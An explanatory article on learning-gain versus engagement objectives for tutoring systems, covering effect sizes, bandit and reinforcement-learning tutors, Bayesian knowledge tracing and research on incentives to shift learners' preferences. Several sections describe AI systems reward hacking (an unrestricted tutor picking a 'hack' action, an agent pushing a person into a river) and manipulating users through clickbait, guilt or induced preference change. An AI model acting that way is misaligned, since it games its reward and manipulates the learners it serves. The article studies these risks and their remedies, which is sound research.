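# Learning-gain and engagement objectives in tutoring systems

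## Learning gain and engagement as objectives

An intelligent tutoring system (or tutor) is software that estimates what a student knows and adapts tasks, hints or explanations to that estimate. Research laboratories built the first ones around 1970. Schools and universities now use tutors for algebra, physics, reading and programming, and the newest run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

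A tutoring system's objective, or reward, is the measured quantity that the system, or the people who tune it, try to maximize. Two possible objectives are learning gain and engagement. Learning gain is how much a student's score on a test taken without help improves from before using the software to after. Engagement is how much the student uses the product. The two often rise together, because students have to use a program to learn from it. But a student can spend a pleasant half-hour on exercises that were already easy and learn little, or learn a good deal from a dull program and never open it again.

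### The outer loop and the inner loop

VanLehn (2006) argued in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* that tutoring systems behave much alike, however different their code, because they run two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task and selects the student's next task. The inner loop runs once per step within a task and determines whether to give a hint before the step, feedback after it, or no help.

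A student solving 2.3x − 19.01 = 23.44 might type 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01, then 2.3x = 42.45, then x = 18.46. Each of these lines is a step. If the student had typed x = 18.45 instead, the inner loop could have marked it wrong and, if the designers had planned for that mistake, identified it as a rounding error. The inner loop also updates the tutor's estimate of the student's skills. After the student finishes the equation, the outer loop uses that estimate to choose the next problem, which might be another equation with decimals or something harder.

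Designers disagree about how freely an inner loop should help. In VanLehn's examples, a physics tutor gives a hint only when the student clicks for one, an algebra tutor also intervenes after two wrong steps in a row, and a tutor for database queries gives no feedback until the student submits the whole answer. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, consider help during a problem part of what separates intelligent tutors from older drill programs, which respond only after the student records a solution.

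A tutoring system can raise the share of correct answers without teaching much if its outer loop chooses easy problems or its inner loop gives the answers away.

### Measuring what a student has learned

A computer can record a student's steps, but learning has to be tested. Learning gain is the score on a test after instruction minus the score on a test before it, with no help on either. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used this simple difference. Students took a 27-question test in the style of the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. They then took a second test with different questions on the same concepts. The video group served as a comparison because people often do better on a second test anyway. Students with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than the video group,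 which is one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27.

In Northcutt and colleagues' study, human and AI tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but never saw the second test. The researchers withheld it from the AI tutors to prevent reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure, for example by drilling students on the exam questions.

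A raw gain has an awkward feature: a student who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. The normalised learning gain divides the improvement by the improvement that was possible. With scores from 0 to 1,

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has improved by 0.30 out of a possible 0.60, so g = 0.5.

Normalised gain became popular through Hake's (1998) *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, which surveyed 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses, built on lectures and recipe-style labs, averaged 0.23, while the 48 that used discussion and immediate feedback averaged 0.48. "Interactive engagement", Hake's term for the second kind, refers to a way of teaching, not to how long students use a product. Hake favoured normalised gain because across these courses it had almost no correlation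 with the class's starting score, whereas raw gain fell as starting scores rose.

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that normalised gain favours groups who start with high scores. This can happen because each percentage point of improvement counts for more when a student starts higher. A student who goes from 80% to 90% has a normalised gain of 0.5, the same as one who goes from 40% to 70%. One more percentage point adds 0.05 to the first student's normalised gain, but only about 0.017 to the second's. A tutor rewarded with the sum of individual normalised gains would therefore receive three times as much reward per point from the stronger student, which is probably not what a school wants.

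A class's gain depends on how it is averaged. If one pupil rises from 20% to 40% and another from 80% to 100%, their individual gains are 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625. But the class average rises from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.4. Hake's definition uses the class averages, but many researchers average the individual gains instead, according to *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014). In real classes the two figures are usually close.

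Researchers compare studies that used different tests by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If tutored students average 75, untutored students average 70 and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 0.25 SD. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations of tutoring systems, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile.

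By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small and one of 0.8 SD is large, but education interventions rarely produce effects that large. Matthew Kraft examined nearly 750 randomised trials and proposed different benchmarks in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, where an effect of 0.20 SD or more is large. The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD, according to the Center for Global Development's summary. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) adds that 36% of the effects in trials with standardised tests were below 0.05 SD.

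### When to test, and on what

Learning gain can be measured with an immediate test, given straight after instruction, a delayed test, given days or months later, or a transfer test, which uses problems on which the student had no tutoring. The choice of test can reverse a result. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises Roediger and Karpicke's experiments with prose passages, in which students who reread the text did better at once, but students who practised recalling it remembered more later. A tutoring system optimised for the immediate test would therefore have learned to assign rereading.

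Delay does not always shrink an effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with access to AI and some without. Access raised scores on an immediate unaided test by 0.27 SD, and the advantage was still there a week later. The two groups' first essays hardly differed, but the students who had used AI wrote better essays when everyone wrote unaided a week later.

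In American schools, the measured effects of tutoring systems are usually smaller on later tests. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, pooled 18 experiments published between 2011 and 2021 and found an overall effect of 0.27 SD. The effect was 0.46 SD on tests given right after the intervention and 0.16 SD on tests at the end of the school year. This gap suggests that early testing can make a product look much more effective, but it does not measure forgetting, because the two figures come mostly from different studies of different software, and one reading tutor supplied half of all the effects.

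Who writes the test matters at least as much. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.73 SD on tests that evaluators wrote locally and 0.13 on standardised ones. Leite and colleagues found 0.48 on researchers' own tests and 0.20 on standardised ones, though the first estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. A local test tends to follow the material the software taught, which can make it a fair check of the lesson but also a narrow one.

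Transfer tests are rarer. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) measured one form of transfer, success on new problems from the topics that came next. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 papers on language-model tutors and found that 10 measured human learning directly and only one measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the other papers had narrower aims and did not claim to show learning. Still, most of what researchers report about these tutors is the quality of their replies.

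### Engagement, and why it is the easier number

For products, engagement means use as recorded in logs: time spent, sessions completed, daily returns, and retention (the share of users still active after some period). For chatbot tutors, it also includes messages sent. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that 96% of students in a school experiment tried their chatbot tutor at least once, while the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Both figures measure engagement, but they give very different impressions of how much students used the tutor.

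Engagement data is very easy to collect. A server logs each time a student opens the program. A company can release two versions of a lesson in the morning and know by evening which one more students finished. To find out which one taught more, it has to interrupt students to test them, and perhaps test them again a month later. Students who quit in the meantime show up immediately in the engagement figures but may never take the second test.

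Learning gains also vary widely between students. In the figures that Northcutt and colleagues report, the standard deviation of the gains is about 16 percentage points, nearly three times the 6-point benefit of AI tutoring. A common rule of thumb is that a trial comparing two groups needs roughly 16/d² students in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That means about 220 students per group for an effect of 0.27 SD, 1,600 for Kraft's median of 0.10, and 6,400 for 0.05. A good pre-test reduces these numbers, and assigning whole classrooms instead of individuals increases them. No school will run a trial of that size for each of the thousands of hints and problems a tutor can choose among.

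Designers use proxies for learning that are easy to measure, such as engagement or a correct answer on the next attempt. According to Adak and colleagues, frequent, immediate rewards are easy for a tutoring system to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy.

A proxy for learning can improve when learning does not, even if no one is gaming it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, who were tested a week later on both practised and unpractised material. Some students worked under a mastery rule, which kept them on an exercise until they showed they could do it. The paper reports that the rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row but did not by itself improve scores on the delayed test.

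Engagement still has some value as a signal. In the quantitative half of the GRE study, students who sent more messages did more correct practice, and students who did more correct practice gained more. This is only a correlation, and keen students may simply do more of everything. The harm from low engagement is harder to dispute. Oreopoulos and Low concluded that their chatbot tutor was held back because students barely used it.

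### How a reward turns into behaviour

People sometimes optimise lessons by hand, keeping whichever version scores better. Increasingly, an algorithm does this, and two kinds of algorithm are common in tutoring.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, such as five hints for one question. It keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each hint, shows the hint with the highest estimate most of the time, and tries the others often enough to correct its estimates. A contextual bandit does the same with separate estimates for different kinds of student, so a beginner and an expert may see different hints.

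A reinforcement-learning system chooses a sequence of actions and adds up their rewards. It learns to value an action by what tends to follow, so it may choose an easy problem that earns no immediate reward because students who have done it tend to succeed on the next three. The difficulty is that when the reward is a good test result at the end, the system has to work out which of the many earlier choices contributed to it.

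Neither procedure depends on what the number measures. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, compared hint-choosing rules trained on different logged outcomes, including a correct second attempt and a completed session. The hints that helped most with the current question were not always best for later ones. If minutes of use replaced correct answers as the outcome, the same code would learn to select whatever keeps students using the system longest.

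### Changing what learners can do and what they want

A tutor can change a student's skills and, separately, the student's preferences. A pupil who could not factor x² + 5x + 6 on Monday may be able to do it by Friday and still dislike it as much as before. A preference shift is a change in what a learner wants or values, as when a pupil who never cared about daily practice comes to hate breaking a 40-day streak, without getting any better at factoring. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same distinction. It counts as a preference any mental process, conscious or not, that produces liking or disliking, and treats capability, meaning psychological and physical skill, as a separate factor.

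Learning gain and engagement are separate objectives, but they interact. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that people on average prefer activities they find easier, so a pupil may come to enjoy algebra because practice has built the skill that makes it easier. The pupil then practises more and improves again. Another pupil who practises out of dread of losing a streak may produce the same log and the same test score, in which case a reward computed from either would treat the two pupils alike. Some ways of changing preferences amount to manipulation, roughly influence that does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and a test score does not show whether the tutor used them.

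An engagement objective rewards a tutor when learners come back, and learners come back when they want to. The tutor therefore has an incentive to influence their preferences, in the sense that changing them would raise its reward. A learning objective may create the same incentive, even though its formula contains only two test scores and nothing about what learners like, because learners have to practise in order to learn and they practise more when they want to.

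## Does rewarding learning remove the incentive to change what learners want?

Rewarding learning does not remove the incentive to change what learners want, but it limits the ways in which doing so can raise the reward. Extra practice raises a learning reward only if it teaches something, whereas it raises an engagement reward either way.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision and its consequences, to check for incentives. One node stands for the decision and another for the utility, the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximize (for a tutor, its reward). Other nodes stand for other relevant factors, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects.

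In their running example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the students' test performance, which is the lecturer's utility. Illness also affects attendance, but putting the lecture online does not change who is ill. The diagram also includes the reviews of the lecturer's latest research paper, which the lecturer cannot change and which do not affect test performance.

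A decision-maker has a control incentive on a variable when it can gain by using its decision to influence that variable. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram can produce a control incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. Attendance is on such a path. Illness affects test performance but is not on such a path, because the lecturer's decision does not affect it. The paper reviews are not on one either, because no arrow runs to them from the decision or from them to the test.

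Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, renamed this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the variable is a tool for getting utility. Their definition compares two expected utilities, given what the decision-maker can observe:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

Here U is the utility under an optimal policy, and U with the subscript is the utility if only X behaved as though the decision had been d. In the lecture example, the second utility could be the test performance of students whose lecture is not online but who attend as if it were. The incentive exists if the two sides differ under every optimal policy.

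Under the path criterion, a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effects along it could be zero. Everitt and colleagues add that the criterion cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. It also does not cover side effects. If a tutor's lessons make a child anxious but the anxiety does not affect the reward, the tutor causes anxiety without having an incentive to do so. An incentive also differs from an intention, which, according to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy.

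For a news feed with an engagement objective, the relevant chain is:

content → preferences → clicks

The posts a feed shows affect what readers like and believe, which affects what they click. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a feed might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional reader's clicks may be easier to predict.

For a tutor with a learning objective, the chain is:

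content → motivation → practice → test score

"Content" here covers everything the tutor can present, including reminders, badges and praise. A clear explanation also improves the test score directly, but one path through motivation is enough to create the incentive. The tutor therefore has a possible control incentive on motivation, as the feed does on preferences. It has none on the pre-test, even though the pre-test appears in the formula for learning gain, because the student takes it before the tutor acts.

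In both chains, the learner's wants are only a means to the rewarded outcome. For a tutor that maximises test scores, making a student more enthusiastic helps only if the student then practises and improves, whereas the feed is rewarded as soon as the learner clicks. How much protection the tutor's longer chain gives depends on how much students learn from the extra practice, which a diagram cannot show.

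### A toy model of pressure and practice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a student's normalised gain is

$$g = 1 - e^{-kh}$$

where h is the number of hours of practice and k measures how much the student learns per hour. The gain rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, because less and less remains to be learned.

A designer is choosing between three versions of a tutor. The first has better explanations, and students use it for 10 hours. The second and third use streaks and reminders to get each student to spend 25 hours. With the second, students practise properly but reluctantly, and learn half as much per hour as with the first. With the third, they maintain their streaks by doing exercises they can already do.

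| Version | k | Hours | Gain | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better explanations | 0.10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| Pressure, real practice | 0.05 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| Pressure, hollow practice | 0.02 | 25 | 0.39 | 0.016 |

An engagement objective that counts hours gives pressure a higher score and scores real and hollow practice the same. A learning objective gives hollow practice a low score, but it still ranks pressure with real practice above better explanations. The students under pressure spend 15 more hours, perhaps resentfully, and gain an extra 0.08.

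Even the lower gain from hollow practice depends on the numbers chosen. The gain depends only on k multiplied by h, so hollow practice would produce a larger gain than the better explanations if the streak kept students going for more than 50 hours. A real tutor can also combine good teaching with pressure. With 25 hours at k = 0.08, the gain would be 0.86, so a tutor that already explains things well can still have an incentive to add streaks.

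Rewarding gain per hour favors better explanations by a wide margin, but if the tutor can influence the number of hours, it would get its highest score by stopping almost at once, having taught almost nothing. With good explanations, the gain is 0.095 in the first hour, compared with an average of 0.063 per hour over ten hours, and the rate is slightly higher still in the first few minutes.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each hour works better. At a penalty of 0.02 per hour, better explanations score 0.43, pressure with real practice 0.21 and hollow practice −0.11. A tutor with good explanations would then score highest by continuing for about 16 hours. But someone has to choose the penalty, and below about 0.005 per hour, pressure again scores highest. The penalty also covers only time, so a tutor that made the same ten hours more effective by making students afraid to fail would not be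 penalized for the fear.

### Which version of the learner should judge?

A designer could reward a tutor for doing what the learner wants instead of for test scores, but the tutor may change what the learner wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as moving between mental states, each with its own way of scoring what a system does. The designer then has to choose whether to use the person's scores from before the change, after it, or some combination.

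In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case with two mental states, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the changed person would give sufficiently higher scores on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

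The same numbers could describe a good maths teacher whose pupil hates the first week of algebra, comes to enjoy it, and is glad to have more. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's judgement of such an example can change with the story, even when the mathematics stays the same. So the mathematical structure alone may not show whether the influence was acceptable.

They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. The table below applies the objectives to a pupil who dislikes algebra in September and might like it by June.

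| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The pupil's at each moment | Rewards making the pupil easier to please |
| Final | The pupil's in June | Permits any influence that the pupil ends up approving of |
| Initial | The pupil's in September | Can lock in the September tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those the pupil would have had without the tutor | Gives up on helping the pupil's preferences improve |
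| Constrained real-time | The pupil's at each moment, but the tutor must leave their development unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The pupil's right now, with no planning ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | All versions, each of which must prefer the tutor to no tutor | One reluctant version can veto everything |

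A blanket rule against influence suits education badly, because Carroll and colleagues themselves observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant. Under the last objective in the table, a pupil who hated homework in September could veto it for the year, even if the same pupil would have been grateful for it by June. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious, and risk doing nothing useful, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

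Shortening the planning horizon to one step prevents a system from gradually changing someone's tastes as part of a long-term plan. But it also gives the system more reason to use clickbait, because the system no longer accounts for the reader's later loss of trust.

A learning-gain objective resembles the privileged one, except that it does not depend on what the pupil wants at any point. A school or company decides that algebra is worth learning, and a test measures whether the pupil has learned it. The tutor therefore gets no extra reward if the pupil becomes easier to please. But the reward also does not depend on whether the pupil ends the year curious, bored or frightened, unless this affects the test score.

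### What the remedies would cost a good teacher

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove or weaken a system's incentive to change users' preferences, mainly for recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos. It is reasonable to want that software to leave people's opinions alone, but teachers are supposed to change people, so these methods suit tutoring systems less well.

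Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions, not for the clicks it actually gets. The feed is then not rewarded for changing the reader's opinions, but is still rewarded for showing posts that suit the original ones. The model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, and one way to ensure this is to train it to predict the response to each post in isolation from the others. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

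For a tutor, the equivalent would be to predict the test score of a student who practised only as much as they originally wanted to. If a teacher got a bored class interested in geometry by having them work out the height of the school from its shadow, the teacher would get credit for the geometry taught in that lesson, but not for the weeks of voluntary practice that followed. Another danger is what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A pupil who begins by wanting only easy worksheets could go on getting them, because the pupil's original preferences favour them. The remedy also gives up much of the appeal of a learning objective by replacing a real test score with a prediction.

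*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. Designers define a set of "safe shifts" and train the system with a penalty for causing shifts outside that set. In simulations, penalised systems stayed significantly closer to users' initial preferences and to the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. The method needs a model of how people choose, and there is no ground truth about human preferences to check it against.

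This rule would penalize a teacher whenever a pupil left the class loving poetry but would have been indifferent to it after random lessons. A school could add a love of poetry to the list of safe shifts. That seems sensible, and schools do this informally, but the designers would again be deciding what pupils ought to want. The penalty would still help discourage changes that nobody would list as safe, such as a dread of missing a day.

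Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They train a system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. In their simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, this agent uses the short path, because it can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to change that position.

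To compute such an objective, designers must estimate how the delicate part would have changed under some default behaviour. They can hold it at its starting value, and Farquhar and colleagues show that scoring against the original preferences is a special case of this. Designers generally cannot separate the paths over several steps by experiment alone, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions.

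If a tutor's designers treated motivation as delicate, the tutor could use enthusiasm that arose elsewhere but could not plan to create it. Under the same rule, a teacher could teach ellipses to pupils who came back from a planetarium wanting to know about orbits, but could not organise the trip to make them enthusiastic. Timed drills that taught multiplication facts directly would still earn full credit even if they left some pupils dreading maths, because the dread would be a side effect.

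Farquhar and colleagues saw this gap in their experiment with a simulated recommender. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop the drift. The simulation assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. So removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unplanned effects are also harmless.

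They also let the recommender keep one kind of influence on users, the loyalty that brought them back more often after good recommendations. They considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service. A tutor's designers might likewise want to allow interest that grows out of success at algebra but not fear of losing a streak. They would have to measure the two separately, since both lead to more practice. They would also need some test of manipulation besides incentives, because a teacher inspiring a class and an app making a user feel guilty can both serve the same reward.

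### Engagement as the reward, mastery as the limit

Two papers from 2026 combine engagement and mastery in one model, in opposite ways. Mastery-Conditioned Constrained Policy Optimisation (*MC-CPO*; Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) keeps engagement as the reward and uses mastery to restrict what the tutor may do.

The system keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the student's mastery of each concept. It may offer a concept only when the student's mastery of every prerequisite has reached a threshold, which was 0.7 in the main simulations. A student who has not mastered algebra will not get calculus exercises, however engaging they might be. As the student learns, more concepts become available.

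Training also caps the running totals of three penalties: too little progress in mastery, too little mental effort, and engagement without any gain in mastery. The algorithm raises a penalty's weight when its total exceeds the cap and lowers the weight when the total is below it. Each cap is a fraction of the total an unrestricted engagement-maximiser would accumulate, so a system that meets the caps does better than that one on these measures but may still not be very good.

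In the smallest experiment, a tutor chose between a "hack" action that earned 1 unit of engagement and taught nothing, and a useful lesson that earned 0.6. An unrestricted algorithm almost always chose the hack, while MC-CPO almost never did and earned 0.6. A third approach, which trained the tutor without restrictions and blocked the hack afterwards, earned nearly nothing because the tutor had never learned to choose the useful lesson. In a five-step version with random learning, MC-CPO still chose the hack about 30% of the time, with large differences between training runs.

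Olukola and Rahimi then used data from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, and XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese maths tutoring platform. They took prerequisite maps of 14 concepts each from the logs, and the tutors taught simulated students.

| Outcome, compared with the unrestricted tutor | Junyi Academy | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | −3.1% | −7.0% |
| Severity index for reward hacking | −18.4% | −39.8% |
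| Mastery gained per episode | +18.3% | +54.0% |
| Training runs that met all three budgets | 0% | 20% |

The severity index multiplies engagement by the size of the three costs. MC-CPO trains directly to reduce those costs, so a fall in the index is not very surprising. The increase in mastery is better evidence, though it is mastery as the simulation defines it. On Junyi Academy, the cost for too little progress rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.707. Oddly, the unrestricted tutor's engagement, severity index and costs on XES3G5M match those from an earlier, purely simulated environment with 15 concepts, to every digit reported in both, so it is unclear how much the real data contributed.

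In a simulation with 25 concepts, Olukola and Rahimi mixed the two objectives by adding a bonus for mastery to the engagement reward. They varied the bonus's weight from 0.05 to 5, but the tutor behaved as if the bonus were not there. They attribute this to mastery rising so little at each step that the bonus was close to zero whatever its weight.

MC-CPO does not remove the incentive to change what learners want, because engagement is still the reward and motivation still affects engagement. In the toy model's terms, the three cost limits would count against hollow practice, but pressure that produced real practice could satisfy all of them. The prerequisite rule governs which concept comes next, so it would not restrict streak reminders.

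### Is a correct answer without an upgrade reward hacking?

Olukola and Rahimi also claim that 26.5% of real students' interactions on Junyi Academy show engagement without a gain in mastery, which they describe as the reward-hacking pattern their method targets. They mention this figure alongside the platform's 16.2 million logged interactions, but they analysed only 340,988 of those, about 2%, and found the pattern in 90,485.

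An interaction counts towards the reward-hacking figure when a student answers correctly but the platform does not raise the student's mastery level. Such interactions could be pointless exercises, but they could also be ordinary practice. If a platform raises a student's level after three correct answers in a row, the first two would count as reward hacking even when the student gets the third right and moves up. Every correct answer from a student already at the top level would also count.

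A correct answer can also be valuable because it strengthens a memory, even if the student's level stays the same. The other 2026 paper explicitly rewards its vocabulary tutor for this, so its model treats the effect as learning, whereas the first model treats it as decoupling.

The figure for XES3G5M was only 3.1%. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the difference to the students, who answered 83% of questions correctly there and 65% on Junyi Academy. A simpler explanation is that mastery was measured differently on the two datasets. Junyi Academy's figures use the platform's own upgrades, while mastery on XES3G5M is a running average of correct answers. A correct answer raises that average almost automatically, so few correct answers occur without a gain.

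In reward hacking, a system pursues a reward in a way its designers did not intend. The 26.5% describes students' answers. It does not show that Junyi Academy chose exercises to maximise engagement, or that these students learned less than they would have with other exercises. A better study would compare a tutor trained on engagement with one trained on learning, and give both groups of students a delayed test. The figure does show that correct answers and platform upgrades often do not coincide, which is a good reason not to measure learning by correct answers alone.

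### Engagement as the chance that a student stays

In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) describe AI-Tutor, a system that chooses which English word a learner should study next. They use learning as the reward and treat engagement as the probability that learning will continue.

The reward has two parts. One is the gain from acquiring a word, which is 1 minus the probability that the learner could already recall it. The other is the increase in the memory's half-life, the time it takes for the probability of recall to fall to 50%. If the half-life of a word is 4 days and the learner last saw it 8 days ago, the probability of recall is

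$$2^{-8/4} = 0.25$$

Studying the word again therefore earns 0.75, plus an amount for making the memory last longer.

Reinforcement-learning systems usually multiply future rewards by a fixed discount factor, such as 0.99 per step. Zhai and colleagues replace it with the estimated probability p that the learner will continue after this step:

$$Q(s, a) = r + p \cdot \mathbb{E}[Q(s', a')]$$

Q is the total reward the tutor expects from choosing word a for a learner in state s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and word.

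Suppose a tutoring system earns a reward of 1 for each hard word it assigns and 0.7 for each easier one. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of hard words is worth 100 and an endless series of easier ones 70, so the tutor assigns hard words. Now suppose the discount factor is replaced by the learner's chance of continuing, which is 80% after each hard word and 95% after each easier one. The hard words are then worth 5 and the easier ones 14, so the tutor assigns easier words.

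The data came from MaiMemo, a vocabulary app, and covered 33,700 learners and more than 23 million study records. These learners had received words at random, which made it easier to estimate the effects of different choices. Zhai and colleagues used half of the learners to build a simulator that predicts recall and quitting, and trained AI-Tutor inside it. They then tested AI-Tutor in a second simulator, built from another 40% of the learners.

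In the test, 1,000 simulated learners tried to master 1,000 words in 28 days, with 150 interactions a day. With AI-Tutor, 31.1% completed the course and the average exam score was 55.9%. With the best competing method, a reinforcement-learning system for scheduling reviews, the figures were 11.2% and 22.4%. When the researchers removed parts of AI-Tutor one at a time, replacing the probability of staying with a fixed discount reduced performance the most.

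The learning paths of individual simulated students suggest how it worked. AI-Tutor began with easier words and raised the difficulty gradually, while the version with a fixed discount introduced many hard words early and failed to keep the student. Reviewing also helped. In another comparison, a version with no reward for strengthening memories had covered more words than AI-Tutor by day 7 (326 against 288), but fewer by the end (691 against 781), and its student scored 51.8 on the exam, compared with 63.2 for AI-Tutor's.

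No real learner has used AI-Tutor in these tests, and the two simulators share a design, so the tests would not show any mistake they share about why people quit. A tutor can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes. This risk applies equally to EDUARDO, a language-model tutor that trains on simulated students.

AI-Tutor has a control incentive on the learner's willingness to continue, because its choice of word affects whether the learner stays, and staying leads to more reward. But staying is valuable only for the learning that the tutor expects to follow. The tutor therefore gains nothing by keeping a student who would learn nothing more, whereas a tutor rewarded for hours of practice would.

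The incentive is fairly harmless here because AI-Tutor can only choose the next word. This lets it keep learners by adjusting the difficulty and the amount of review. If the designers also let it send notifications, the same formula would favour whichever messages stopped people from quitting, including ones that made them feel guilty.

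## Cognitive Tutor: practice until estimated mastery

Cognitive Tutor is a series of mathematics programs from the American company Carnegie Learning, which sells the current version as MATHia. The software gives a student practice on a skill until it estimates that the student has probably learned it, then moves the student on. A student who does well therefore gets less practice, whereas an engagement objective would favour more.

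### Following a student's steps

The tutor's designers write the skills of algebra as rules, each with a condition and an action. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, one rule might be "if a number is added to the x term, subtract it from both sides", and another "if x is multiplied by a number, divide both sides by it". The tutor matches each of the student's steps to one of these rules, a process called model tracing (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014, *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*). It flags a wrong step at once, so the student can try something else. A student who is stuck can ask for increasingly specific hints, the last of which usually gives the answer.

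The algebra course consists of units, each divided into sections with their own sets of skills. According to *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017), the tutor updates its estimate of a student's mastery of a skill whenever the student gets a step right, gets it wrong or asks for a hint. Once the estimate for every skill in the section passes a threshold, usually 0.95, the student moves on to the next section. The tutor also promotes students who have worked the maximum number of problems without reaching mastery, so that they don't get stuck, and teachers can move students manually.

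### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The estimates come from a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and keeps a probability, P(L), that the student knows it. Each skill has four numbers, which developers usually estimate from earlier students' answers:

- The prior is the chance that the student knows the skill before practising it. In this example it is 0.40.
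- The guess rate, g, is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the step right anyway, here 0.20.
- The slip rate, s, is the chance that a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong, here 0.10.
- The learning rate, t, is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one step of practice, here 0.15.

Suppose the student's first answer is correct. The tutor applies Bayes' rule:

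$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)(1-s)}{P(L)(1-s) + (1-P(L))\,g} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.90}{0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.20} = 0.75$$

The top line is the chance that the student knows the skill and doesn't slip. The bottom line adds the chance of a lucky guess, so it covers every way of getting the step right. The tutor then allows for the possibility that the student learned something from the step:

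$$P(L)_{\text{new}} = 0.75 + (1 - 0.75) \times 0.15 \approx 0.79$$

If the first answer had been wrong, the calculation would have compared the chance of a slip with the chance of not knowing the skill and failing to guess:

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,s}{P(L)\,s + (1-P(L))(1-g)} = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.48} \approx 0.08$$

The learning step would have brought this back up to 0.22. The table continues the example for a few more answers.

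| Answers so far | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.79 |
| Correct, correct | 0.95 |
| Correct, wrong | 0.42 |
| Wrong | 0.22 |
| Wrong, correct | 0.62 |
| Wrong, correct, correct | 0.90 |
| Wrong, correct, correct, correct | 0.98 |

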